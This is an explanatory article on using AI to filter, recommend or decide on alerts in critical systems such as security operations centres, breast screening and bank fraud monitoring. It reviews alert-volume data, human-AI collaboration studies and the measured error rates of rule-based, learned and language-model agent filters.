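# AI in place of human analysts in critical systems: sifting data, recommending and deciding

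## What analysts do in critical systems and what a machine can take over

A critical system is one whose failure could kill or seriously injure people, or cause large losses of money, property or private data. Examples include power grids, telephone networks, railways, hospitals and banks. These systems constantly produce data, such as network traffic, X-ray images or payment records, and organisations employ analysts to read it and find the few items that need a decision. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of that reading and, in some places, also makes the decision.

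The definition follows Laplante, Milojicic and colleagues, in *AI and Critical Systems* (2020), a forecast for the following five years. They expected AI to relieve analysts of sifting through masses of data, and added that it "can also make many of those decisions if properly trained". They thought the public might be ready for critical systems that run without human supervision, but said a system would have to explain its decisions, recognise when it was unsure, and call in a human operator in those cases. They also warned that a single disaster could bring calls to restrict the technology severely.

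The five years are up, and the forecast has held up better on sifting than on deciding. Finance has the best figures. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms reported using AI, up from 58% two years earlier. The Stack, in *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, reported from the same survey that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous, and most models served functions where an error would have a small impact. Those numbers are two years old, and according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* the two regulators are working on an update, which may well show a jump. CIO Dive reported a June 2026 finding by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, that 62% of financial firms had deployed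 AI agents (systems built on a language model that choose their own steps and use tools) and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. These figures count firms, though, so they presumably include any firm with one agent acting alone on something trivial.

Network security teams seem more hesitant. Flashpoint, which sells information about cyber threats, surveyed security teams in 2026. Sandle (2026) reported in *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?* that almost half of the organisations were using or piloting agents for threat intelligence. Palmer (2026) reported in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* that 25% of teams were actively deploying AI.

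### One alert, from sensor to action

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its detection software raises an alert for each item that may need attention. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed a real attack from the records of the centre at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Their reconstruction shows the four stages of the work: collecting, analysing, deciding and acting.

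At 03:42 on 10 November 2021 an attacker got into a database server through an account that had no password. The centre's monitoring tool was recording network traffic, which is the collecting stage, but the break-in did not set off an alert. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server and used it to probe machines elsewhere on the internet. The server contacted 250 of them within five seconds. This matched a rule in the monitoring tool, so the software began the analysis on its own and sent the first alert at 03:44.

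Over the next three and a half hours, the server set off about 1,100 alerts. The average machine on that network sets off 0.14 in a four-hour window. At 07:11 an analyst concluded that an attacker controlled the server and disconnected it from the network. An hour later the team confirmed that one of the downloaded files was malicious.

In the same attack, the attacker had also scanned at least 35 machines inside the centre's own network, looking for a second way in. The monitoring tool detected the scans, and an automatic router blocked them with no analyst involved. A machine therefore handled the scans through all four stages, while on the same night and in the same building it responded to the other line of attack by raising an alert and waiting for a person.

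In the analysing stage, a junior analyst in most centres looks at each alert first and either closes it or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (2025), describe four kinds of evidence that the analyst should ideally check, in this order: whether the alert is relevant to the customer, what other alerts surround it, how the affected machine normally behaves, and what signs there are of an attack and of its success. They then listened to five junior analysts thinking aloud through 400 investigations. The analysts often worked from assumptions and skipped relevant evidence, and the order of their steps varied from person to person. In an earlier evaluation by Kersten's group, the odds of classifying an alert correctly rose by 167% when analysts followed the order.

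Analysts' results are uneven too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own centre and asked whether each was a true or a false alarm, and why. The analysts were right in 83% of answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence was associated with better explanations. The sample is small and comes from one centre, but these analysts mostly could not explain their own decisions, which Laplante and colleagues asked machines to do. A fair test of a machine compares it with how people actually perform, which few organisations have measured.

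The same four stages appear in breast screening. In England, a clinic takes X-ray images of each woman's breasts, and the official guidance *Breast screening* (updated in 2024) requires two people to read them. Their findings determine whether the woman returns to routine screening or comes in for assessment, with a third reader or a small panel settling disagreements. Acting on a recall means more imaging, a clinical examination and, if indicated, a needle biopsy, according to the *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*.

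To monitor transactions, a bank collects records of payments. Software compares each payment with known fraud patterns and the customer's past behaviour, and an analyst examines the ones that stand out. The analyst closes the alert or escalates it, and the bank may then hold the payment, freeze the account or report the customer to the authorities.

These jobs differ greatly in how much of the data people look at. Under the English rules, two people read every set of breast images. People never see most payments or network connections, because software has already picked out the ones worth checking. Banks and security centres already use machines for some of the sifting, and the open questions are about how much more of it machines should do.

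### How to count the errors

Suppose that 100 payments pass through a detector and 10 of them are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all cases that are of the kind sought, is 10%. A false alarm is a harmless payment that the detector flags, and a miss is a fraudulent one that it leaves alone. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone.

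Most detectors produce a score for each case, and the organisation sets a threshold, the score above which the system treats a case differently. Here is the same imaginary detector at two thresholds:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Misses | 2 | 1 |
| False alarms, out of 90 harmless payments | 9 | 18 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |

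With the lower threshold, the detector caught one more fraud and raised nine more false alarms, but its ability to distinguish fraud from legitimate activity did not change. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor who quotes a sensitivity without the specificity at the same threshold.

Real base rates are usually much lower than 10%. In 2024/25 the English screening programme found 19,291 cancers, or 9 for every 1,000 women screened, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). The true base rate is a little higher, since screening misses some cancers. Real cases are even rarer in network security. The rarer they are, the larger the share of flagged cases that will be false alarms, even with a good detector.

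### The volume in one security centre

Security centres seldom let outsiders count their alerts, which makes the Illinois data valuable. Yang and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts from April 2018 to July 2022. The centre averaged 134,738 alerts a day up to August 2020, a period that included a wave of scanning by a network of hijacked devices, and 24,965 a day from December 2020 on, when it had better-tuned rules. The often-quoted range of 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day comes from these two averages, not from daily lows and highs.

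For the second period, Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts by cause. About 27% came from attempted attacks that failed. Another 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, meaning that the software correctly detected what its rule described but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Tests by outside security firms working with the centre produced 2.7 million of these, and a further 2.6 million were notices that some logging had failed. The researchers could not explain 24% of the alerts, even with help from two of the centre's analysts.

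The remaining 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts, or about 0.01%, came from real attacks. Even this small share somewhat overstates how useful the alerts were, because they came from just three attacks, and the database break-in described above accounts for 1,101 of them. One of the other two, in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, set off a single alert in 20 months of data.

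Specialists disagree about whether to count benign triggers, where a rule correctly fires but the case is harmless, as false alarms. Their choice changes any error rate they report. An engineer who maintains the rule may not count them, since the rule worked. But an analyst still has to open and close each alert, so it makes sense to count them as false alarms when judging a whole system.

The automatic router handled 44.9% of the alerts in the second period, leaving about 13,800 a day. If the centre's nine staff shared these evenly, each would have about 1,500 alerts a day, or 25 hours of work at one minute per alert. Nobody can do this, so people skim, and an important alert can go unread for hours.

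Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 produced no relevant alert from the network monitor, so reading alerts better would not have caught them. The centre learned of them from account holders or from other parties and tools. These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and they leave out alerts from software on individual computers, so a company's figures could be quite different.

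The worked examples from here on use a simplified centre that receives 50,000 alerts a day, 5 of which belong to real attacks. The volume lies between the two Illinois averages, and the share of real cases, one in 10,000, matches the Illinois figure.

### Filtering, recommending, deciding

An organisation with such a queue can use a machine in three ways, and the differences between them matter more than the kind of AI used.

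A filtering machine uses fixed rules, learned scores or its own investigation to remove alerts before any analyst sees them, and people examine the rest. Closing an alert unseen is also a decision, and it takes effect without anyone's approval, though vendors tend to present filtering as the modest option. If the alert belonged to a real attack, the organisation may not find out until the damage appears somewhere else.

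Where the machine recommends, it gathers the evidence on an alert and proposes to close or escalate it, and an analyst decides. Every case gets a human review, at least nominally, but analysts have as many decisions to make as before. A centre with 50,000 alerts a day would in practice have to filter them first, and its analysts would see recommendations only on the alerts that remained.

When a machine decides, it closes the case or acts on it, and people find out afterwards, if at all. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 publications, 87 of them in depth, and concluded that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. It also found hardly any working examples of a closer partnership in which analyst and machine adapt to each other.

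Their conclusion is about AI with broad discretion, but narrower automatic decisions have been routine for years. The Illinois router makes decisions of this kind. Its designers meant it to be conservative, and it blocks only what matches a pattern they trust. Even so, Yang and colleagues' figures show that nearly four in ten of the alerts it acted on had a benign explanation. The most persistent "attacker" in the records, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the centre's staff had set up to test the router and had never documented.

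## Choosing which part of the work to hand over

An organisation can usually automate part of a job and leave the rest to people. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed deciding separately for each part whether to automate it, and a lot of later research builds on their scheme. They split a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In the Illinois attack, these stages were collecting, analysing, deciding and acting.

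Each stage can have its own level of automation, from none to complete. A hospital, for example, could leave a diagnosis entirely to software and the treatment entirely to a doctor. At the deciding stage, a machine at a low level of automation offers a person several options. At a higher level it picks one and goes ahead unless the person objects, and at the highest level it acts alone. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

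Take the first alert from the Illinois attack, about a server that was probing other machines. A security centre could automate each stage a little or a lot:

| Stage | A little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Software records the traffic, and the analyst searches the records | Software pulls together the server's logins, downloads and connections |
| Analysing | Software notes that the traffic matches a rule | Software concludes that an attacker probably controls the server |
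| Deciding | Software lists possible responses | Software chooses to disconnect the server unless the analyst objects |
| Acting | The analyst types a command to disconnect it | Software disconnects it |

For this alert, the Illinois centre had plenty of automation in collecting data, a little in analysing it and none after that, and the server stayed online for almost three and a half hours. Better automatic analysis that put the login without a password next to the three downloads might have shortened that time without giving software the power to disconnect a server.

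A machine that makes recommendations does most of the analysing and part of the deciding, while a filter does all the analysing and deciding for every alert it removes.

### When the automation breaks down

Eighteen experiments, mostly from the 1990s and 2000s, compared different degrees of automation on the same task, such as controlling drones or an industrial process. Automation at a higher level or of a later stage counted as a higher degree. The results can be combined into a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how consistently performance rises or falls as the degree of automation increases.

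More automation usually meant better results while the machine worked, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. When the machine broke down and people had to take over by hand, more automation tended to mean worse results, with a correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments. With more automation, people also tended to have less work and a poorer grasp of what was going on.

Performance after a breakdown worsened most sharply when automation went from analysing information to choosing a response. Six of the experiments compared these two kinds of automation. In that group, the correlation with routine performance was +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. A plausible reason is that choosing an action forces people to keep track of the situation, so people who have been accepting a machine's choices know less about the situation when the machine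 stops.

This puts the risky step earlier than many buyers would expect. A tool that gathers and summarises the evidence on an alert is still analysing. If it also recommends that the analyst close the alert, it has moved into deciding, even though the analyst still makes the final decision.

The exact figures deserve caution. The correlations measure how consistent an effect was, not how large, and the −0.90 is based on at most six experiments. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In these experiments, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped completely, whereas a security tool can keep running and give a wrong answer about one alert. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the field should move away from constrained, artificial situations, and that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The direction of the result is plausible,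 but the figures don't show how much a working security centre would lose.

### A person and a machine on the same case

The usual argument for having an AI recommend is that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) checked this against 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

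To pool the results, they used a measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects a bias in small samples. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers pool experiments that used different scales. Suppose analysts working alone classify 70% of alerts correctly, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A g of 0.5 would mean analysts with the machine classify about 75% correctly.

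People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). On average, the experimenters would have got better results by using only the stronger of the two.

When people were better than the AI at a task, combining the two gave better results than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies found both patterns using the same experimental set-up. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the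 final decision and so could overrule the AI even on tasks it did better.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Hardly any of the studies overlapped with the earlier ones, but the pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

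The −0.35 figure is less reliable than one might expect from the headline number of papers. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a measurement of the AI alone. Eight of those experiments were outliers, and without them the loss shrinks to −0.20. Chance in sampling also can't account for about 94% of the variation between effect sizes, and an average over such different tasks is a poor forecast for any one hospital or bank.

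AI agents also searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the update. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step themselves. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. The second agent also checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is reassuring, but the researchers point out that different models can make the same mistakes.

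The more useful finding for someone designing a system is that, in the update, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031 when compared with the better of the person or the AI alone). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none. This one is weak evidence, because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the analysis exploratory. Experiments that divided the labour may also have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had fixed the division in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance.

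Still, the idea has some older support. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment on a simulated control task in which a person and a system did significantly worse when they generated options together than when either generated them alone.

These averages have two limitations for critical systems. An organisation can only choose the better performer, human or machine, if it knows which one that is, and average accuracy treats all errors alike. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be right to keep a person in the process who lowers the average but catches rare, very serious mistakes. That would need evidence too, since a person who overrules the machine at the wrong times may also add such mistakes.

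### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better machine

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, examined how pairing a person with an AI goes wrong. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's estimated probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists served as the correct answer.

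The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, and they took 4% longer. They did take the predictions into account, since the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their errors by 4%.

The average hides gains and losses that cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure. A person who combined the information correctly could only have gained from having more of it, so Agarwal and colleagues set out to find the mistake. They described each radiologist's final estimate like this:

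log-odds of the final estimate = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and they let us combine evidence by adding. Someone who weighed everything correctly would have b and d both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it.

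Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI supplies independent evidence that should multiply the odds by four. The radiologist should then put the chance at 50%, but with the estimated weights arrives at about 30%.

Giving the AI too little weight would waste some of its value, but could not by itself make anyone worse off. The harm came from double counting. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as an independent second opinion, but it was based on the same X-ray they had read, so it added less information than they assumed. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although combining the two correctly would have lowered them.

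Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether it should be read by a radiologist, the AI, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. Their rule picks the option with the lowest total cost, which is the expected cost of errors plus about $10 for the radiologist's time if one is used. The radiologist with AI is rarely the cheapest option. When the AI is confident that nothing is wrong, it does better alone than a radiologist who has seen its prediction, and it saves the radiologist's time. When the AI is unsure, the radiologist does better without seeing its prediction.

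So the experiment supports dividing the cases between the AI and people rather than having both work on every case. A security centre that copied the policy would let the AI close the alerts it classified with high confidence and pass the rest to analysts without a verdict attached. Many tools that make recommendations instead show their verdict on every alert, including the ones where it is most likely to mislead.

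This conclusion depends on how the radiologists used the AI and on which AI they had. If they had combined the information correctly, the best policy would have given many more cases to radiologists with AI. 48% of the participants improved with AI, and better training might raise that share. The AI was also a 2019 model that used only images. A current system that also used the patient's notes would probably leave the radiologist with less to add, which would shift more cases to the AI alone.

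### The automated part may not be the slow part

Accuracy is only one reason to automate. Many organisations have too few analysts, and the time they save by automating a step depends on how long analysts previously spent on it.

Norway's breast screening programme has two radiologists read every set of images, as England's does. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated the time saved if AI replaced one of them. Reading the images took 6.5 full-time years of work in 2024 across all 16 breast centres, so replacing one reader would save about 3.3. Reading made up only 9% of the radiologists' total workload, and the change would bring it down to 4.5%. The real saving may be smaller, because the estimate allows a minute per reading and the measured average was 41 seconds.

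Much of the remaining screening work comes after the reading. Assessing a woman who has been called back takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, so a small rise in recalls adds more work than a large cut in reading removes. If the recall rate went up from 3.2% to 5.5%, assessments would take 10.8 full-time years instead of 6.2, which more than cancels the saving. On the same assumptions, the break-even point is a recall rate of about 4.9%. Hovda and colleagues note that trials have so far found either no change in recalls or a modest increase, so a loss on that scale seems unlikely. They think the AI's main benefit might be finding more cancers. That is a good reason to buy it, but it would not fix a shortage of staff.

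A security centre can make the same mistake. An analyst might spend ten minutes on an alert: seven gathering evidence from various tools, two weighing it and one writing it up. A machine that proposes a verdict saves two minutes at most, and perhaps none if the analyst checks the verdict properly. A machine that gathers the evidence could save seven, and the analyst still decides what to do.

### Questions to ask, in order

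Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, propose choosing the AI's role mainly by the risk and complexity of the task. They would let it act alone on simple, low-risk work, and have it criticise people's decisions where the work is complex and the stakes are high. Risk obviously matters, but a grid of risk and complexity leaves out where the time goes and who is more accurate. An organisation choosing among filtering, recommending and deciding could start with those:

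1. **Which step takes the time?** Time a sample of real cases from start to finish, including the work that follows a decision. If most of the time goes on gathering evidence, automate that first. The organisation may not need to hand over any decisions.

2. **Can people look at every case?** With 50,000 alerts a day, the simplified centre has to filter, and what remains open is how. A breast screening programme can have a person look at every case, so it should filter only if it has evidence that doing so is safe.

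3. **Who is more accurate alone, on these cases?** Measure people alone, the machine alone and the two together. A vendor's trial that compares only assisted with unassisted analysts cannot show whether the analysts add anything. If people are clearly better, recommending is promising. If the machine is clearly better, having a person review each of its answers may lower accuracy, and needs some other justification, such as a legal duty or the prevention of rare disasters.

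4. **What do people know that the machine does not?** The undocumented test scanner in Illinois is an example. Where such knowledge can be written down, give it to the machine. Where it can't, keep the cases that depend on it for people.

5. **Can the machine tell its easy cases from its hard ones?** If so, divide the cases: the machine handles those it is sure about and people handle the others. Try this with and without showing people the machine's verdict, as the radiologists did better on uncertain cases without it. If the machine is as often wrong when it is confident as when it is not, it should neither filter nor decide.

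6. **What does a wrong decision cost, and can anyone reverse it?** Blocking an outside address for an hour is cheap to undo, and a machine can reasonably do it alone. Disconnecting a hospital's records server may not be. For decisions of that kind, a person can decide first and then have the machine argue against the decision, which is the critic's role that Afroogh and colleagues describe.

7. **Who would do the work if the machine stopped tomorrow?** If the answer is nobody, the organisation should either build a second system or have analysts keep choosing the response themselves on a regular share of cases. The hours this takes belong in the estimate of what the machine will save.

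## Building the filter: rules, learned scores and agents that investigate

A security centre can shorten its queue with hand-written rules, anomaly detection, scores learned from analysts' past decisions, or AI agents that look for evidence before they decide. Each kind fails differently, which is a good reason to combine them.

| Filter | What it needs | What it misses | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
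| Hand-written rules | Experts who know both the attacks and the local network | Attacks nobody has described | A flood of alerts, or silence |
| Anomaly detection | A record of ordinary activity | Attacks that resemble ordinary work | Alerts whenever the organisation changes something |
| Learned scores | Many past decisions by analysts | Whatever the analysts tend to overlook | Similar alerts vanish from the queue together |
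| Agents | Searchable logs and a capable language model | Evidence outside the searches they choose | A well-written report with the wrong conclusion |

### Hand-written rules

A rule describes a suspicious pattern, and software raises an alert whenever activity matches it. Rules need very little computing power, and an analyst can read one and see why it triggered an alert.

A lot of legitimate work also looks suspicious. *Carbon Filter* (2025), a paper on products that monitor individual computers for attacks, reports that such rules can generate tens of millions of alerts a day for a single customer. The filter it describes, which thousands of customers already use, cut false alarms by more than 82%.

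Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured the trade-off between finding attacks and avoiding false alarms in a simulated company with 200 staff, 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. One set of rules found 69% of the attacks but raised 4,310 false alarms a day. Canale then added exceptions, as security teams do, for the people and machines that kept triggering rules harmlessly. False alarms fell to 62 a day, while the share of attacks found fell only to 60%.

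The tuned rules found 85% of attacks of the types that existed when Canale tuned them, but only 22% of attacks of types added afterwards. A security team would not notice this drop from its own records, because a missed attack raises no alert. Exceptions that nobody removes make the problem worse over the years.

### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector learns what is normal for each person, machine or account and flags departures from it. A common measure is the z-score:

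z = (today's value − usual average) ÷ usual standard deviation

If a clerk reads an average of 200 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 50, a day with 500 records has a z-score of 6, and almost any threshold would catch it. Nobody has to describe the attack in advance, but the detector needs a period of ordinary activity to learn from. If an attacker is already inside during that period, the attacker's activity becomes part of the baseline.

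Most unusual events are harmless. In Canale's simulation, detectors of this kind found 56% of attacks and raised 317 false alarms a day. The results depended heavily on what the detectors compared events with. Detectors that ignored the time of day raised alerts on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 attacks hidden in the copying of data between sites. After Canale added comparisons with the usual level for that hour or data link, the system found 29 of 39 bulk data thefts with no extra false alarms. Canale designed this fix after seeing which attacks the system had missed, so it would probably do less well on other attacks.

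Weak signals become more useful when software adds them up for each person or machine. Canale gave each one a risk between 0 and 1 and updated it with every new signal:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − w), where w = s ÷ (1 + f/10)

Here, s is the signal's score and f is the number of times its rule fires each day, so a rule that fires constantly adds little to the risk. Suppose a server sets off three rules in quick succession, each with a score of 0.8. If each rule fires 10 times a day, w is 0.4, and the risk climbs from 0.4 to 0.64 and then 0.78, which is over the alert threshold of 0.7. If each fires 190 times a day, w is 0.04 and the risk only reaches 0.12.

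With a milder discount for frequent rules, this method found 62% of attacks at 290 false alarms a day. The discount in the formula cut the false alarms to 30 a day and found just as many attacks, but it also made attacks harder to detect when they triggered common signals. When the simulated company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, "new program" became a common signal, so the discount applied to it, and the system went from finding 70% of attacks by new malicious programs to finding 5%.

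### Scores learned from analysts' decisions

A centre that has employed analysts for years has a record of which alerts they closed and which they examined further. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that learned from such a record at Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. Ndichu and colleagues found field evidence of this kind in only a small subset of the studies they reviewed in depth.

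When a new alert arrives, AACT looks up how analysts handled similar ones, meaning alerts of the same type or about the same account or machine. For each group it calculates an investigation rate:

investigation rate = similar alerts that analysts investigated ÷ similar alerts that they finished with

It does this for the past day, week and month for the customer concerned and, in the case of alert types, across all customers as well. A model made of many small decision trees combines these rates with a few other facts, such as how long ago this type of alert last appeared, to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate. If the probability falls below a threshold, AACT closes the alert before anyone sees it.

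Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Its miss rate, the share of alerts worth investigating that it closed, was 1.36%. Sophos measured this by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, with every alert type equally represented. A centre that copies this method should weight the types by their real volume before calculating an overall rate.

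At a rate of 1.36%, AACT would have wrongly closed about 5,700 of the 3.1 million alerts, an average of less than one a week per customer. This estimate assumes that analysts would have investigated 13.5% of the alerts, the same share as in the dataset that Turcotte and colleagues used for development. Most real attacks set off several alerts, and in all but two cases AACT had passed another alert from the same event to analysts.

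AACT missed two attacks entirely, both because of analysts' own mistakes. It learns what to close only from analysts' decisions and has no independent way to recognize an attack. If an analyst wrongly closes five alerts about a stolen account, the investigation rate for that account drops, so AACT may close the sixth by itself and nobody gets a chance to notice the mistake. Customers report most wrong labels in time for the next training run, but the running system uses recent decisions within minutes.

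The measured miss rate has the same weakness, because it counts disagreements with analysts. If AACT closes a real attack and the analyst who checks the sample also thinks it harmless, the miss is not counted. In the study of 12 analysts by Moosmann and colleagues, 17% of the answers were wrong.

Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to decisions on which several analysts agree. They also exclude from AACT's training data any alerts that AACT itself closed. Otherwise, every automatic closure would count as further evidence that such alerts are harmless.

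A learned score also needs enough context, and it may not beat a much simpler method. *CT0* (2026) tested a cybersecurity model on 1.59 million alerts from simulated networks, giving it little more than the type of each alert and a rough count. The test assumed staff had time to review a quarter of the alert groups. Ranking the groups by the model's score kept 6.0% of those that contained attacks, while ranking them by their number of alerts kept 42.4%. Picking at random would have kept about 25%. Anyone buying a learned filter should ask how it compares with a plain count.

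### How an agent investigates

Rules and scores apply the same procedure to every alert. An agent chooses what to look up next, as an analyst does. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, describe a simple version:

1. A fixed query summarises the network log: how many events it holds, which alerts are most common and which addresses are involved.
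2. A language model reads the alert and the summary. It picks up to four prepared searches, may write one of its own, and chooses keywords to look for in other logs.
3. The model summarises what the searches found.
4. The model reads only that summary and gives a verdict: malicious, harmless, uncertain, or in need of another round of searching. It can go round the loop twice.

The models' verdicts were significantly more accurate with this workflow than without it, though the test used one made-up alert and the logs of one web server.

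Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built the larger test, ALERT-BENCH, for *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded logs from a simulated company network under attack into a working log-search system. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, including 225 that belonged to the attack. For each one, an agent received only the alert, ran its own searches and closed or escalated it.

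All the agents used the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same search tools, but Tsegai and colleagues organised them in five ways:

- **Single pass:** the agent makes up to three searches and decides.
- **Step by step:** each result determines the next search, up to five.
- **Majority vote:** three step-by-step investigations run separately, and the most common verdict wins.
- **Self-critique:** the agent investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it.
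- **Checking questions:** the agent investigates, writes questions to test its verdict, answers them and revises it.

The single pass did best, but it still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The majority vote missed 54.2%, and the checking questions missed 70.2% even though they used more than six times as much text per alert as the single pass. These agents escalated only 8.5% to 14% of alerts, so a centre using any of them would have had a short queue but would not have known which attacks were missing from it.

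### Why the agents closed real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues went through the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three patterns.

The agents treated an empty search as evidence of safety, but a search can also come back empty because the agent chose the wrong name or time window. The step-by-step agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Empty searches don't explain all the misses, though, since about two-thirds came in investigations that had found some records.

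Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. The self-critique corrected 16 verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the checking questions corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In most of the self-critique's reversals, the agent had found nothing new and only reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

The agents also did not require more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, although they should, because a wrong closure can do far more damage than a wrong escalation. Four of the five agents made fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating one. The step-by-step agent averaged 0.92 before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

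### A redesign with separate roles

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the investigation among three roles played by a language model and one played by ordinary software:

- **The Strategist** decides what to search for, up to five searches per round, and then commits itself to a proposed verdict with the evidence for it.
- **The Executor** is the ordinary software. It runs the searches and writes the results to a log that no role can alter afterwards. It records "found nothing" and "search failed" as different results.
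- **The Adversary** sees the proposed verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and for missing evidence that could change the verdict.
- **The Judge** weighs the verdict against the challenge. It can close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation is complete enough. Otherwise it escalates the alert or asks for another round, up to three in total.

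In one case, an account logged in to its mailbox seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The Strategist took this for an automated attack. The Adversary pointed out that no logins had failed or come from outside, which fits a mail program reconnecting, and the Judge closed the alert.

Using the same model on the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11, compared with less than $0.02 for the single pass.

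This is a big improvement, but the test was narrower than its size suggests. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and, in this sample, none of the harmless ones. Someone who knew that in advance could have escalated everything from those two rules and closed the rest. This would have missed five attack alerts, compared with AIDA's seven, and raised no false alarms. AIDA did not have this information, but its 3.1% miss rate mostly measures how well it recognises one kind of web scan. It caught only one of the five attack alerts from other rules or stages, which included two attempts to gain administrator rights.

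The division of roles may not explain most of the improvement. When Tsegai and colleagues let the Strategist decide alone on a subset of 300 alerts, it caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full team, with less than a fifth of the text. Adding the Adversary and the Judge cut false alarms from five to one, but the overall difference between the Strategist alone and the full team could be due to chance. In the full test, all 31 of the Judge's reversals removed a false alarm, and none kept open an attack alert that the Strategist had wanted to close.

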